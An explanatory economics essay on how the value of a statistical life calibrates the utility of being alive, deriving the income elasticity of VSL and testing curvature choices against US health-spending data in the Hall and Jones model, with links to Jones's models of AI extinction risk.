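# Health spending and the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life as tests of utility-of-life calibrations

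## What the value of a statistical life says about the utility of being alive

Economists describe how well a person's life is going with a utility function, a formula that converts yearly consumption of goods and services into a single number. They usually only need to compare richer lives with poorer ones, but comparing living with not living also requires them to decide how much utility there is in being alive at all. Models of advanced AI require this comparison because they involve a trade-off between faster consumption growth and some chance of human extinction. The optimal level of risk in these models depends largely on the value of a year of life and how fast that value rises as people get richer.

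Economists usually calibrate the utility of being alive to the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they estimate from what people pay for small gains in safety. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Robert Hall and Charles Jones showed that a utility function fitted to VSL also implies how health spending, and VSL itself, should change as a country grows richer. Those implications can be tested against data.

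### Measuring VSL

Suppose 1,000 people would each pay $2,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 1,000. Across the whole group that cut adds up to one expected death fewer, and together they would pay $2 million for it. Their VSL is $2 million. The general rule is to divide the payment by the change in risk, here $2,000 by 0.001. (Hall and Jones use the same figures for what it costs to prevent a death, as opposed to what people would pay, but the arithmetic is identical.)

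VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and it holds only for small changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The name causes confusion, and the agency at one point proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction".

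Researchers can infer what people would pay for safety from the choices they make. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than safe ones that are otherwise alike, and the difference is a price for risk. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, used wage data from 1968 in which an extra one-in-1,000 risk of death went with about $4 more a week. Over fifty working weeks that comes to $200 a year, which implies a VSL of $200,000, or $630,000 in 1986 dollars. Researchers can draw similar inferences from purchases of smoke detectors or safer cars. Wage data cover only people of working age and mainly accidental deaths, and workers may misjudge the risks they run, according to *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, a chapter of a 2025 OECD report. Rosen also worried that people who mind danger less are the ones who take dangerous jobs, so their wages understate what everyone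 else would want for taking the same risks.

The alternative is to survey people about how much they would pay to reduce the risk of death. A survey might ask respondents to imagine a city of 10,000 people where a new regulation would prevent one early death a year, and to state the most they would pay for it. Or it might show them a series of cards, each listing a few programmes that differ in cost and in the risks they reduce, so that researchers can infer the value they place on safety from their choices. Researchers can survey people of all ages and state the size of the risk exactly. But because respondents don't have to hand over any money, they may name sums they would not actually pay.

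Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. One Australian wage study that the OECD describes produced estimates from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars, depending on the statistical specification. A survey in Kuwait produced estimates of $18 million to $32 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* pools more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries. Its averages are $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries and about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries.

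Governments have to choose a figure for VSL. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department calculates each year's figure by adjusting the 2012 one for changes in prices and real incomes. Because this method assumes that VSL rises with income, the increase is not evidence that Americans have come to value safety more as their incomes grew.

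### Why death sits at zero

Flow utility, u(c), is the well-being a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Its curvature, γ, is the percentage by which marginal utility (the utility of a little extra consumption) falls when consumption rises by one percent. When consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to a half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2.

Economists put the utility of being dead at zero, which can look like a strong claim about death. Rosen shows why it is harmless. Take a person who survives with probability p. Alive, the person enjoys utility a(c). Dead, the person consumes nothing, so Rosen simply writes down a constant, M. Expected utility is then

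p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M.

Subtracting M, the utility of death, from the utility of both states doesn't change the ranking of any gamble, and it simplifies expected utility to p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. Setting the utility of death to zero is therefore a choice of scale. The ranking depends only on the difference in utility between life and death, which u(c) now measures.

### When the level of utility matters

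Most choices that economists study do not depend on the level of utility. If someone is dividing $80,000 between this year and next, adding five units of utility to each year alive raises the two-year total by ten for every possible split, so the best split stays the same. The same is true of choices about working hours. Rosen concludes that no amount of data on consumption or labour supply can reveal M, the utility of being alive relative to death, because M drops out of the conditions that govern those choices.

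Once people can choose how long to live, adding a constant to flow utility affects their choices. In the simplest model that Hall and Jones use, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by flow utility, so the constant is also multiplied by life expectancy. Following Rosen, they point out that the constant makes long lives more attractive relative to rich ones.

Suppose flow utility is a constant plus log c, with today's consumption set to 1, and someone can have either 40 more years at today's consumption or 44 years at 80 percent of it. If the constant is 1, the shorter, richer life is better, with total utility of 40 against about 34. If the constant is 6, the longer life is better, with about 254 against 240. Two people who differed only in this constant would make the same decisions about saving, work and investment, but they would value medical care differently.

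Many earlier papers left the constant out, and Hall and Jones observe that this confined them to values of γ between zero and one. With γ above 1 and no constant, flow utility is negative at every level of consumption, so the model implies that everyone would be better off dead.

### Fitting the intercept

The function that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses to weigh AI-driven growth against extinction has the same form as the one in his earlier work with Hall:

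u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1, and

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The constant ū is the intercept (Hall and Jones write b). When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so ū is also a ceiling on flow utility.

To find ū, Jones begins with a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old American who can expect to live another 40 years. That is $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. This is the life-year ratio,

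v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Dividing utility by marginal utility, u′(c), converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. A year can be worth more than everything consumed in it because the conversion values every dollar at the utility of the last one spent, which buys something fairly dispensable, while the first dollars buy food and shelter.

Substituting the utility function into the ratio gives v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ). If we set today's consumption to 1 and γ to 2, this simplifies to v = ū − 1, so a ratio of 6 means ū = 7.

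The ratio of 6 is sensitive to the VSL and consumption figures used. The later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) keeps the $10 million VSL but uses 2023 consumption of $56,000. Remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. With the US Department of Transportation's 2023 VSL of $13.2 million, the ratio rises to 5.9.

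Discounting matters more, because dividing the VSL by 40 treats a year of life in the distant future as worth the same as this one. If people discount future years at 3 percent, a VSL of $10 million corresponds to about $430,000 a year, and the ratio is nearly 11. The estimates in Rosen are just as sensitive to the discount rate. For workers earning $20,800, the value of a year is $19,660 at a zero interest rate and $58,330 at 8 percent, so the ratio is 0.9 or 2.8. A ratio of 6 is a reasonable round number, but it would be hard to argue that it is better than 4 or 10.

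### What a single VSL figure leaves open

Even a perfect measurement of the ratio would leave a gap. Jones refits ū for every value of γ so that v stays at 6, and the formulas above then give the following, with today's consumption at $40,000:

| Curvature γ | Intercept ū | Flow utility today | Ceiling on flow utility | Yearly consumption at which life is no better than death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
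| 1 (log) | 6 | 6 | none | about $100 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | about $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 | about $11,100 |

In every row, flow utility today is 6 and marginal utility today is 1, whatever the curvature. The curves all pass through the same point with the same slope and differ only away from it. A VSL estimate measures the ratio of flow utility to marginal utility at that point, so it fits all the curves equally well. One VSL figure is enough to determine ū once γ has been chosen, but it doesn't help in choosing γ.

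The same thing happens in the larger model of Hall and Jones, who aim for a VSL of $3 million for people in their late thirties. An intercept of 26.00 matches that target when γ is 2, but so do intercepts of 22.12 when γ is 2.5, 30.53 when γ is 1.5 and 131.87 when γ is 1.01, all just as exactly. (An intercept depends on the units of consumption, so these numbers can't be compared with Jones's 7.) Hall and Jones take their preferred γ of 2 from research on saving over time, asset prices and labour supply.

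The last column of the table is a problem for the more curved functions. Jones says that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At a fiftieth of American consumption, the function with γ = 2 puts flow utility at −43, far worse than death, whereas log utility gives about +2. Yet the OECD reports a positive VSL for low- and middle-income countries, which suggests that people in poor countries do pay to stay alive. It seems safest to trust the γ = 2 function near and above today's American consumption, but not far below it.

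The curves separate quickly above today's consumption level. If consumption doubles, the life-year ratio rises from 6 to 6.7 under log utility, to 13 when γ is 2, and to 25.5 when γ is 3. Evidence about people at different incomes can therefore distinguish between the curves, which a single VSL figure cannot do. Hall and Jones identify two sources of such evidence.

One test is how health spending changes with income. As people get richer, a third car or another television adds less and less to a year, but an additional year in which to enjoy what they already have does not lose its appeal in the same way. If utility is sharply curved, the share of spending that goes to health should therefore rise with income, provided that extra spending keeps extending life. If it stopped doing so at, say, age 100, health spending would stop rising too, however curved the utility function.

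The other test is VSL itself, which should rise faster than income. Hall and Jones considered this a strong prediction. They cited two early studies that supported it and left careful testing to later work.

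## How curvature fixes the growth of the value of life with income

A short formula relates how much faster VSL should rise than income to the curvature of flow utility and the life-year ratio. The formula can also be solved for the curvature that would produce a measured change in VSL with income.

### Deriving the formula

A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars, or $240,000 at Jones's ratio of 6 and consumption of $40,000. The elasticity of this value with respect to consumption, ε, is the percentage by which it rises when consumption rises by one percent.

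The elasticity of a fraction is the elasticity of the top minus the elasticity of the bottom. Start with the top. One percent more consumption is 0.01c extra dollars, and each adds u′(c) to utility, so utility rises by 0.01·u′(c)c. As a proportion of u(c), that is 0.01 times u′(c)c/u(c), which is the life-year ratio turned upside down. The elasticity of utility is therefore 1/v. On the bottom, marginal utility falls by γ percent, by the definition of curvature, so its elasticity is −γ. Subtracting gives

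ε = 1/v − (−γ) = γ + 1/v.

Suppose γ is 2, v is 6 and consumption rises 1 percent, from $40,000 to $40,400. Utility rises about 0.17 percent and marginal utility falls about 2 percent, so the value of a year of life rises about 2.17 percent, from $240,000 to roughly $245,200.

Kaplow (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion*, derives the same two terms from a model in which a person chooses how much to spend on staying alive. Richer people have more to lose by dying, because each year brings them more utility (the 1/v term). They also give up less utility with each dollar they spend on safety (the γ term). Unless curvature is very low, the second effect matters far more than the first.

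Kaplow treats the 1/v term as about 0.1 under log utility and close to zero when γ is well above 1. These values are a little too small because his utility functions have no intercept fitted to VSL. Under them, life is no better than death at a consumption of one dollar a year. With γ at 2, a year of life at a consumption of $40,000 would then be worth about 40,000 times that amount, or $1.6 billion. If the intercept is fitted so that a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, the term is 0.17.

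Raising the ratio from 4 to 10 lowers the term from 0.25 to 0.10. Uncertainty about VSL and discounting therefore changes ε by only 0.15, though it makes the intercept hard to determine.

### Why log utility is enough

The table applies the formula at v = 6, with today's consumption set to 1. For each curvature, it also gives the intercept that produces a ratio of 6 and shows how ε changes if people become richer.

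| Curvature γ | Intercept ū | ε today | ε at ten times today's consumption | Value that ε approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −4 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 1 (log) | 6 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.17 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3 |

Hall and Jones write that the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption if γ is larger than 1. This is true, but a weaker condition will do. The formula puts ε above one whenever

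γ > 1 − 1/v,

which at a ratio of 6 means any γ above five-sixths, or 0.83. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, give the same condition in different symbols. Log utility passes comfortably, with an elasticity of 1.17.

Under log utility, the value of life rises slightly more than in proportion to consumption. When someone's consumption doubles, the marginal dollar is worth half as much to them, so they should pay twice as much for the same safety. That accounts for an elasticity of one. But the life they are protecting has also become better, which makes them willing to pay a bit more than twice as much. This second effect is easy to miss because the usual intuition about log utility is based only on marginal utility.

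An observed elasticity slightly above one therefore isn't evidence for utility functions curved sharply enough to have a ceiling. At a ratio of 6, a function has a ceiling only if the elasticity ε is above 1.17.

### What the intercept has to do with it

Now drop the intercept. With γ below 1 and ū = 0, the life-year ratio is 1/(1−γ) at every level of consumption, and the formula gives

ε = γ + (1 − γ) = 1.

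If a researcher leaves out the intercept, the income elasticity of the value of life is exactly one for any γ, regardless of the data. The researcher also can't choose γ freely, because only γ = 0.83 produces a ratio of 6.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) works through this case in a model where each generation decides whether to do research that will probably raise consumption but might kill everyone alive. In the paper's algebra, without an intercept, the value of life rises in exact proportion to consumption, and if research is worth the risk for one generation, it is worth it for all of them. The paper's summary, however, describes γ below 1 as the case where the value of life rises more slowly than consumption. A fitted intercept can make the elasticity greater or less than one.

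Which side depends on the sign of the intercept. Fitting a ratio of v at today's consumption of 1 requires

ū = v − 1/(1−γ).

When v is 6, the intercept is positive if γ is below 0.83 and negative if γ is between 0.83 and 1. For γ below 1, the intercept is the flow utility of someone who consumes nothing, because c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is zero when c is zero. So, in this family of functions, VSL can rise more slowly than consumption only if a year of life with no consumption is better than death.

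At γ = 0.5, flow utility is 4 at zero consumption and 6 at today's American level, so someone with no food or shelter would have two-thirds of the well-being of an average American. This isn't a literal prediction, since the function is only meant to describe people near the level of consumption where researchers fitted it. Still, the implication is strange, and it gives some reason to expect an elasticity of at least one before looking at the evidence.

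Above γ = 1 the intercept is positive again, because it has to outweigh a negative consumption term. Close to γ = 1 the intercept is very large in magnitude, −94 at γ = 0.99 and 106 at γ = 1.01, because the consumption term is also very large and has the opposite sign. The two still add up to 6. This is why the intercept Hall and Jones report for γ = 1.01 is so much larger than their others.

### What happens as people get richer

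When γ is above 1, the life-year ratio grows without limit as consumption rises, so 1/v approaches zero and ε falls towards γ. With γ at 2, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the ratio from 6 to 69 and lowers ε from 2.17 to 2.01. Hall and Jones describe the same pattern. In their model, each one percent of extra consumption makes a life-year slightly more than γ percent more valuable, and the excess over γ shrinks as people get richer.

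The elasticity ε rises as consumption falls. At half of today's American consumption, the γ = 2 function has a ratio of 2.5 and an elasticity of 2.4. If everyone shared this utility function, VSL should respond more strongly to income in poorer countries than in richer ones.

Under log utility, the ratio also rises without limit, but much more slowly, in line with the logarithm of consumption. In Jones's model of dangerous research, this is still enough to end growth eventually. Research in the model is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds roughly v times the probability of disaster. Suppose each round of research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a one-in-1,000 chance of death. Research should then stop once v reaches about 20. If v starts at 6, consumption has to triple to reach that point with γ = 2, and to grow more than a million-fold under log utility.

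### From consumption to income, and from a year to a lifetime

The formula describes the value of one year of life and how it changes with consumption, whereas VSL studies measure the value of a whole remaining life and how it changes with income.

Income and consumption grow at the same rate if people spend a constant share of their income on health. If the health share rises, what is left for consumption grows more slowly than income. In the American data that Hall and Jones use for 1950 to 2000, income per person (private consumption plus government purchases) grew by 2.31 percent a year and consumption by 2.08 percent, because the health share rose from 5.2 to 15.4 percent. Consumption therefore grew by 0.9 percent for each one percent of income growth, so the elasticities in the table should be multiplied by 0.9 to get elasticities with respect to income. This lowers the elasticity for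 γ = 2 from 2.17 to 1.95, and the elasticity for log utility to 1.05, still just above one.

The income elasticity of VSL is similar to that of the value of a single year of life. For someone whose consumption is steady, VSL is the value of a year multiplied by R, the number of years they can expect to live, with later years discounted. If richer and poorer people have the same R, the two elasticities are equal. If richer people live longer, the elasticity of R is added. American life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years between 1950 and 2000, while income roughly tripled, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.1. This is a rough guide at best, since the figure for a middle-aged adult would differ and discounting reduces the value of years added at the end of life.

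Murphy and Topel also count a person's saving in the value of a year, because people who stay alive keep earning money that pays for consumption at other ages. This hardly affects the elasticity. If saving equals a fifth of consumption and grows in proportion to it, the elasticity for γ = 2 and v = 6 drops from 2.17 to 2.13.

All of this assumes that the richer person is richer for life. A one-time gain of $5,000, spread over forty years, barely changes consumption in any year, so it should barely change VSL. Studies that compare people by a single year's income will pick up some of these temporary differences and may therefore underestimate the elasticity.

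### Working back to curvature

Rearranging the formula gives the rule for interpreting measured elasticities:

γ = ε − 1/v.

At a ratio of 6, the implied curvature is the measured elasticity minus 0.17. An elasticity of 0.5 implies a curvature of 0.33, an elasticity of 1 implies 0.83, and an elasticity of 1.5 implies 1.33. A study would have to find an elasticity of about 2.2 to support the γ = 2 that Hall and Jones prefer. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, uses the same rule to question the curvature in Jones's AI models.

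Including the adjustments for income and longevity, the rule becomes

γ = (income elasticity of VSL − income elasticity of R)/k − 1/v,

where k is the percentage rise in consumption that goes with a one percent rise in income. With the American figures of 0.1 for longevity and 0.9 for k, an income elasticity of 1 implies a curvature of (1 − 0.1)/0.9 − 0.17, or 0.83. The two adjustments cancel, and the simple rule gives the right answer. At an income elasticity of 2 they don't quite cancel, and γ comes out at 1.94 instead of 1.83. Given how widely VSL estimates vary, a difference of 0.1 is not worth much worry, and the simple rule will usually do.

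### Three published calibrations

Economists who estimate the value of longer lives have chosen quite different curvatures. They have mostly based the choice on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. In these utility functions, that elasticity equals 1/γ.

Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, set the intertemporal elasticity of substitution at 1.25, which makes γ 0.8. Their elasticity of utility is 0.346, so v is 2.9, and their intercept is −16.2. At that v, the value of life grows faster than income if γ is above 0.65, and their γ of 0.8 implies an income elasticity of 1.15. They wanted to value gains in life expectancy in poor countries as well as rich ones, and low curvature suits that purpose. Under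 their function, income has to fall to about $350 a year before life is no better than death, compared with $5,700 under the γ = 2 function in Jones's calibration.

Murphy and Topel set the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at 0.8, so γ is 1.25. They derive the intercept from the assumption that a 50-year-old man would rather be dead than live on less than a tenth of his current consumption. These assumptions give a ratio of 3.1 and an elasticity of 1.57.

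That ratio is much lower than Jones's 6 mostly because their measure of consumption includes the value of free time. For a man who earns $60,000, this broader measure comes to $120,000. They value a year of his life at $373,000, which is 3.1 times the broader measure and 6.2 times his earnings.

With the one-tenth cutoff unchanged, raising γ from 0.83 to 1.43 roughly doubles the reported value of a year, from $229,000 to $471,000. Applying the formula to those figures gives elasticities from 1.36 to 1.68. All are above one, as they must be when the utility function makes life at zero consumption worse than death.

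For Hall and Jones, with γ at 2, any life-year ratio between 3 and 10 gives an elasticity between 2.1 and 2.3.

| Calibration | γ | v | ε | Value of a life-year if consumption grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker, Philipson and Soares | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.15 | 13 times today's |
| Murphy and Topel | 1.25 | 3.1 | 1.57 | 28 times today's |
| Hall and Jones | 2 | 3 to 10 | 2.1 to 2.3 | 109 to 130 times today's |

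The last column is calculated from each utility function and allows for the change in ε as consumption rises. The three calibrations would be hard to tell apart for small changes in income. After a tenfold rise in consumption, which would take about 23 years at the 10 percent growth rate in Jones's AI model, their values for a year of life differ by a factor of eight or more. None of the three groups chose γ to match evidence on how VSL varies with income, so this evidence can serve as an independent check on all three calibrations.

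## The Hall and Jones model of the health share

The life-year ratio and the curvature of utility also determine how much a society should spend on health. Hall and Jones show this in a simple model with one decision. They then build a larger model with twenty age groups and use American data to estimate what health spending achieves.

### Splitting income between health and everything else

In the simple model, a person has income y each year, spends h of it on health and consumes the rest, c. Health spending buys life expectancy, f(h), with diminishing returns. The risk of death is the same at every age and nobody discounts the future, so lifetime utility is life expectancy times flow utility. The person chooses c and h to maximise

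f(h)·u(c), subject to c + h = y.

At the best split, moving another dollar from consumption to health makes no difference. The dollar adds f′(h) years of life, each worth u(c), and it costs u′(c) of utility in each of the f(h) years the person lives. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

f′(h)·u(c) = f(h)·u′(c), or f′(h)/f(h) = u′(c)/u(c).

Both sides can be written in more familiar terms. The health production elasticity, η, is the percentage gain in life expectancy from one percent more health spending, so the left side is η/h. The right side is 1/(vc), by the definition of the life-year ratio. Therefore h/c = ηv, and if s = h/y is the health share,

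s/(1 − s) = η·v.

Suppose someone consumes $40,000 a year and spends $8,800 on health, a health share of 18 percent. One percent more health spending costs $88 a year, or 0.22 percent of consumption. At a ratio of 6, losing one percent of consumption lowers flow utility by a sixth of a percent, so losing 0.22 percent lowers it by about 0.037 percent. The spending is worthwhile if it makes life at least 0.037 percent longer, or about 11 days in 80 years. A health share of 18 percent is therefore optimal only if η is about 0.037.

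That is close to what other researchers have found. Gallet and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The impact of healthcare spending on health outcomes*, pooled 65 studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results, and estimated an elasticity of life expectancy of about 0.04. With v at 6, this makes a health share of 19 percent optimal. The optimal share varies a lot with v, from 14 percent when v is 4 to 29 percent when v is 10, so the check can detect a wildly wrong calibration but not a moderately wrong one.

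Gallet and Doucouliagos also report a larger elasticity for death rates, about −0.13. In the simple model, life expectancy is the inverse of the death rate, so the two elasticities would be equal in size. In real populations, death rates rise steeply with age. Someone who avoids dying at 85 soon faces another risk of death, so a one percent fall in death rates adds much less than one percent to life expectancy.

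### The race between consumption and health care

As people get richer, v rises and raises the health share. The elasticity of v with respect to consumption is ε − 1, because v is the value of a life-year divided by consumption. When v is 6, this elasticity is 1.17 if γ is 2 but only 0.17 under log utility. But η may fall as the easy ways to extend life run out. Hall and Jones call this a race between the diminishing marginal utility of consumption and diminishing returns to health care.

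The table compares the effect of doubling consumption under each utility function, starting from a ratio of 6 and a health share of 18 percent.

| Curvature γ | Life-year ratio after doubling | Optimal health share if η stays the same | Fall in η that would keep the share at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6.7 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 13 | 32% | 54% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 48% | 76% |

With log utility, the health share rises only if η hardly falls. With γ = 2, the share would still rise a little even if η halved.

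How fast η falls depends on the form of diminishing returns. In a 2004 draft, Hall and Jones consider a case in which each extra percent of spending adds a fixed number of days to life instead of a fixed percentage. η is then inversely proportional to life expectancy. The rise in American life expectancy between 1950 and 2000 would have lowered η by about 11 percent, while consumption nearly tripled. Under log utility, these diminishing returns would slow the rise in the health share but not reverse it.

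### What curvature would explain 1950 to 2000?

In the same draft, Hall and Jones also use the simple model to infer the utility function from American health spending, assuming that this spending was optimal in both 1950 and 2000. They attribute the whole gain in life expectancy to spending and better medical technology, which gives an η of 0.044. For health shares of 5.2 and 15.4 percent to be optimal, v must then have been about 1.25 in 1950 and 4.2 in 2000. A curvature of 1.71 produces this change.

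If medicine accounts for only two-thirds of the gain, η is about 0.029, v in 2000 has to be 6.2, and γ is about 1.85. So the result is not very sensitive to how well medicine works, but it is much more sensitive to the assumption that spending was optimal in both years. If Americans spent too little on health in 1950, the optimal share rose by less than the actual share, and γ is lower.

The fitted model also implies a VSL of $8.1 million in 2000, which Hall and Jones thought was at the upper end of the reasonable range. They note that the value is much lower in the full model, where the risk of death depends on age.

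### The full model

The full model follows people in five-year age groups, from 0–4 to 95–99. A planner who gives equal weight to everyone alive divides the country's resources between consumption and health care for each group. The model leaves out insurers and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, because Hall and Jones wanted to know how much the country ought to spend, whatever its institutions.

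An extra dollar of consumption is worth the same at every age in this model, so the planner gives everyone the same consumption. Health spending differs by age, and the planner spends on each group until the cost of saving one more life equals the value of a life at that age. That value includes the person's future utility and whatever they will produce beyond what they consume and spend on health.

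To solve the model, Hall and Jones need to know how many lives health spending saves. They measure health status at each age as the inverse of the death rate, leaving out accidents and homicides, and assume that a one percent increase in health spending raises health status by a fixed percentage that differs by age. But almost everything that might lower death rates changed between 1950 and 2000. Spending rose, medical technology improved, people got more schooling, and many gave up smoking, so Hall and Jones cannot separate these causes using trends alone.

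Hall and Jones get around this by assuming that spending and technology together explain two-thirds of the trend fall in non-accident mortality at every age. The elasticity for an age group is then roughly two-thirds of the growth rate of its health status, divided by the growth rate of spending on it. If a group's death rate fell by 2 percent a year while spending on it grew by 4.5 percent, its elasticity would be about 0.3.

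Their estimates range from 0.25 to 0.40 for the very young and the middle-aged, and fall to 0.042 for the oldest group. Ten percent more spending would cut deaths from illness by roughly 2 to 4 percent among the middle-aged, but by only 0.4 percent among people in their late nineties. These are elasticities of death rates at particular ages, so they are not comparable with the 0.037 for life expectancy. As fewer people die young, a larger share of deaths occurs at ages where spending has little effect, so returns diminish faster than in the simple model.

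### Is two-thirds the right share?

Hall and Jones concede that it would be a stretch to call two-thirds a consensus. Some research they cite finds that places with more medical resources are not much healthier, which suggests that much additional care does little good. Other studies find large benefits from particular treatments, especially for heart disease. According to The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, the economist David Cutler matched clinical trial results to actual mortality and credited medical advances with as much as two-thirds of the fall in deaths from cardiovascular disease.

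For life expectancy as a whole, medical care's share of the gain may be closer to half. Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life*, attribute 35 percent of the 3.3 years that Americans gained between 1990 and 2015 to pharmaceuticals, 13 percent to other medical care and 44 percent to public health. Medical care therefore accounts for 48 percent, although this estimate covers a later period than Hall and Jones study and includes deaths from drug overdoses, which lowered life expectancy.

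Hall and Jones also run their model assuming that health spending and medical technology account for half of the decline in mortality, rather than two-thirds. This lowers the elasticity of health with respect to health spending by a quarter at each age and raises the cost of saving a life by a third, so the optimal health share is lower.

### What it costs to save a life

The elasticities imply a cost of saving one more life at each age. This cost equals health spending per person, times the number of people alive for each non-accident death, divided by the elasticity. The table gives some of these costs in 2000 dollars.

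| Age | Cost in 1950 | Cost in 2000 | Cost per year of life saved, 2000 | Yearly growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10,000 | $590,000 | $8,000 | 7.8% |
| 20–24 | $1.17 million | $8.52 million | $155,000 | 4.0% |
| 40–44 | $160,000 | $1.89 million | $52,000 | 4.9% |
| 60–64 | $50,000 | $880,000 | $47,000 | 5.9% |
| 80–84 | $40,000 | $750,000 | $125,000 | 6.1% |

Saving the life of a 40-year-old cost about $1.9 million in 2000, or $2.5 million if medicine accounts for only half of the fall in mortality. The VSL estimates that Hall and Jones reviewed ran from about $2 million to $9 million. The United States was therefore spending about the right amount on people in their early forties if the VSL was at the bottom of that range, and far too little if it was at the top.

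The last column of the table does not depend on the two-thirds assumption, because each age group's elasticity is constant over time and so cancels out of the growth rate. For people in their early forties, the cost of saving a life grew 2.1 times as fast as income. If spending was always optimal, this cost equalled VSL, so VSL also grew 2.1 times as fast as income, which is close to what γ = 2 implies. But the same reasoning gives 3.4 for children under five and 1.7 for people in their early twenties, and it is hard to see why VSL would have grown at such different rates. It seems more likely that spending was not optimal at every age.

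A 2005 draft by Hall and Jones takes that view. Research on wages suggested that VSL had grown only about 1.6 times as fast as income. If so, a life in 1950 was worth much more than it cost to save, and the country was spending too little on health.

Spending on the elderly is harder to judge. In *Valuing Statistical Life Using Seniors' Medical Spending*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2023) apply a set-up similar to that of Hall and Jones to the actual choices of about 22,000 Americans aged 67 to 97. They estimate that an extra $1,000 of care lowers the chance of dying in the following year by about 0.4 percentage points, which implies spending of about $250,000 for each death avoided. The Hall and Jones figures for people in their seventies and early eighties are about three times as high, even before adjusting for inflation, so their model may understate how much care reduces the risk of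 death in old age.

However, the seniors did not seem to put a high price on survival. Taking into account patients' out-of-pocket costs, Ketcham and colleagues infer a VSL of about $402,000 at age 67. They repeated the analysis in 200 ways, and the average VSL was below $1 million every time. At those values, the costs in the table give little reason to spend more on people over 65.

### Calibration and projections

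In the baseline, γ is 2, the intercept is 26 and the VSL in 2000 for people in their late thirties is $3 million. The planner discounts future utility at about 1.7 percent a year, and income keeps growing at its historical rate. The health share is health spending divided by private consumption plus government purchases. Hall and Jones sometimes call this a share of GDP, but health spending's share of GDP is smaller because GDP also includes investment.

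In most of Hall and Jones's nine runs, the optimal health share exceeds 30 percent by 2050, about twice the actual 15.4 percent in 2000. Across all the runs, it ranges from 23 to 45 percent.

The curvature parameter γ determines whether the optimal share rises and how fast. The runs with different γ all match the same VSL in 2000, so their paths cross around 2010. The share rises when γ is 1.5, 2 or 2.5, and it rises faster the higher γ is. It gradually falls when γ is 1.01, which is almost log utility.

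In the near-log run, the optimal health share falls to 23 percent by 2050, so it must have been above 23 percent in 1950. Americans actually spent 5.2 percent that year. Someone who accepts log utility and the estimated health technology would have to conclude that the country was spending less than a quarter of the right amount.

Yet log utility produces a rising health share in the simple model with a constant η. It fails to do so in the full model because returns to health care diminish quickly there. The case against log utility therefore depends on the estimated health technology as well as on preferences.

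Hall and Jones suspected that returns to health spending diminish too quickly in their model. In their runs, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years in 2050, whereas the historical gain of 1.7 years per decade would take it to 85.5. Actual life expectancy has since been closer to their projection than to the historical trend. According to *The US life expectancy rebound*, American life expectancy was 79.0 years in 2024, having risen by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019. A straight line from 76.9 in 2000 to 81.5 in 2050 passes through 79.1 in 2024, while the historical trend would have reached 81. Overdose deaths, which have little to do with returns to medical spending, explain part of the slowdown, but slower progress against cardiovascular disease also contributed.

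### The level comes from VSL

A higher assumed VSL raises the whole path of the optimal health share. If the VSL is $5 million instead of $3 million, the optimal share in 2000 is 28 percent, almost double the actual share. Hall and Jones acknowledge that $3 million is towards the low end of the estimates. The US Department of Transportation used that figure at the time, but the EPA used $6.2 million.

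Choosing a VSL of $3 million makes the baseline look more successful than it is. The optimal and actual health shares in 2000 are fairly close at that value, but they would be far apart with a VSL from the middle of the range. The level of health spending is therefore weak evidence for the model. A higher VSL would imply either that Americans were spending much too little on health or that health care saves fewer lives than Hall and Jones estimate.

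The health share rises further in a run where better health makes each year more enjoyable as well as making death less likely. Hall and Jones fit this effect to surveys in which people compare a year in poor health with a year in good health. The fitted function implies that a 65-year-old would give up 82 percent of her consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. Hall and Jones attribute this to sharply diminishing returns to consumption, which, with γ at 2, make even a modest gain in utility worth a great deal of money. Readers who find 82 percent implausible have some reason to doubt that utility is so sharply curved.

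### How much the choice of γ matters

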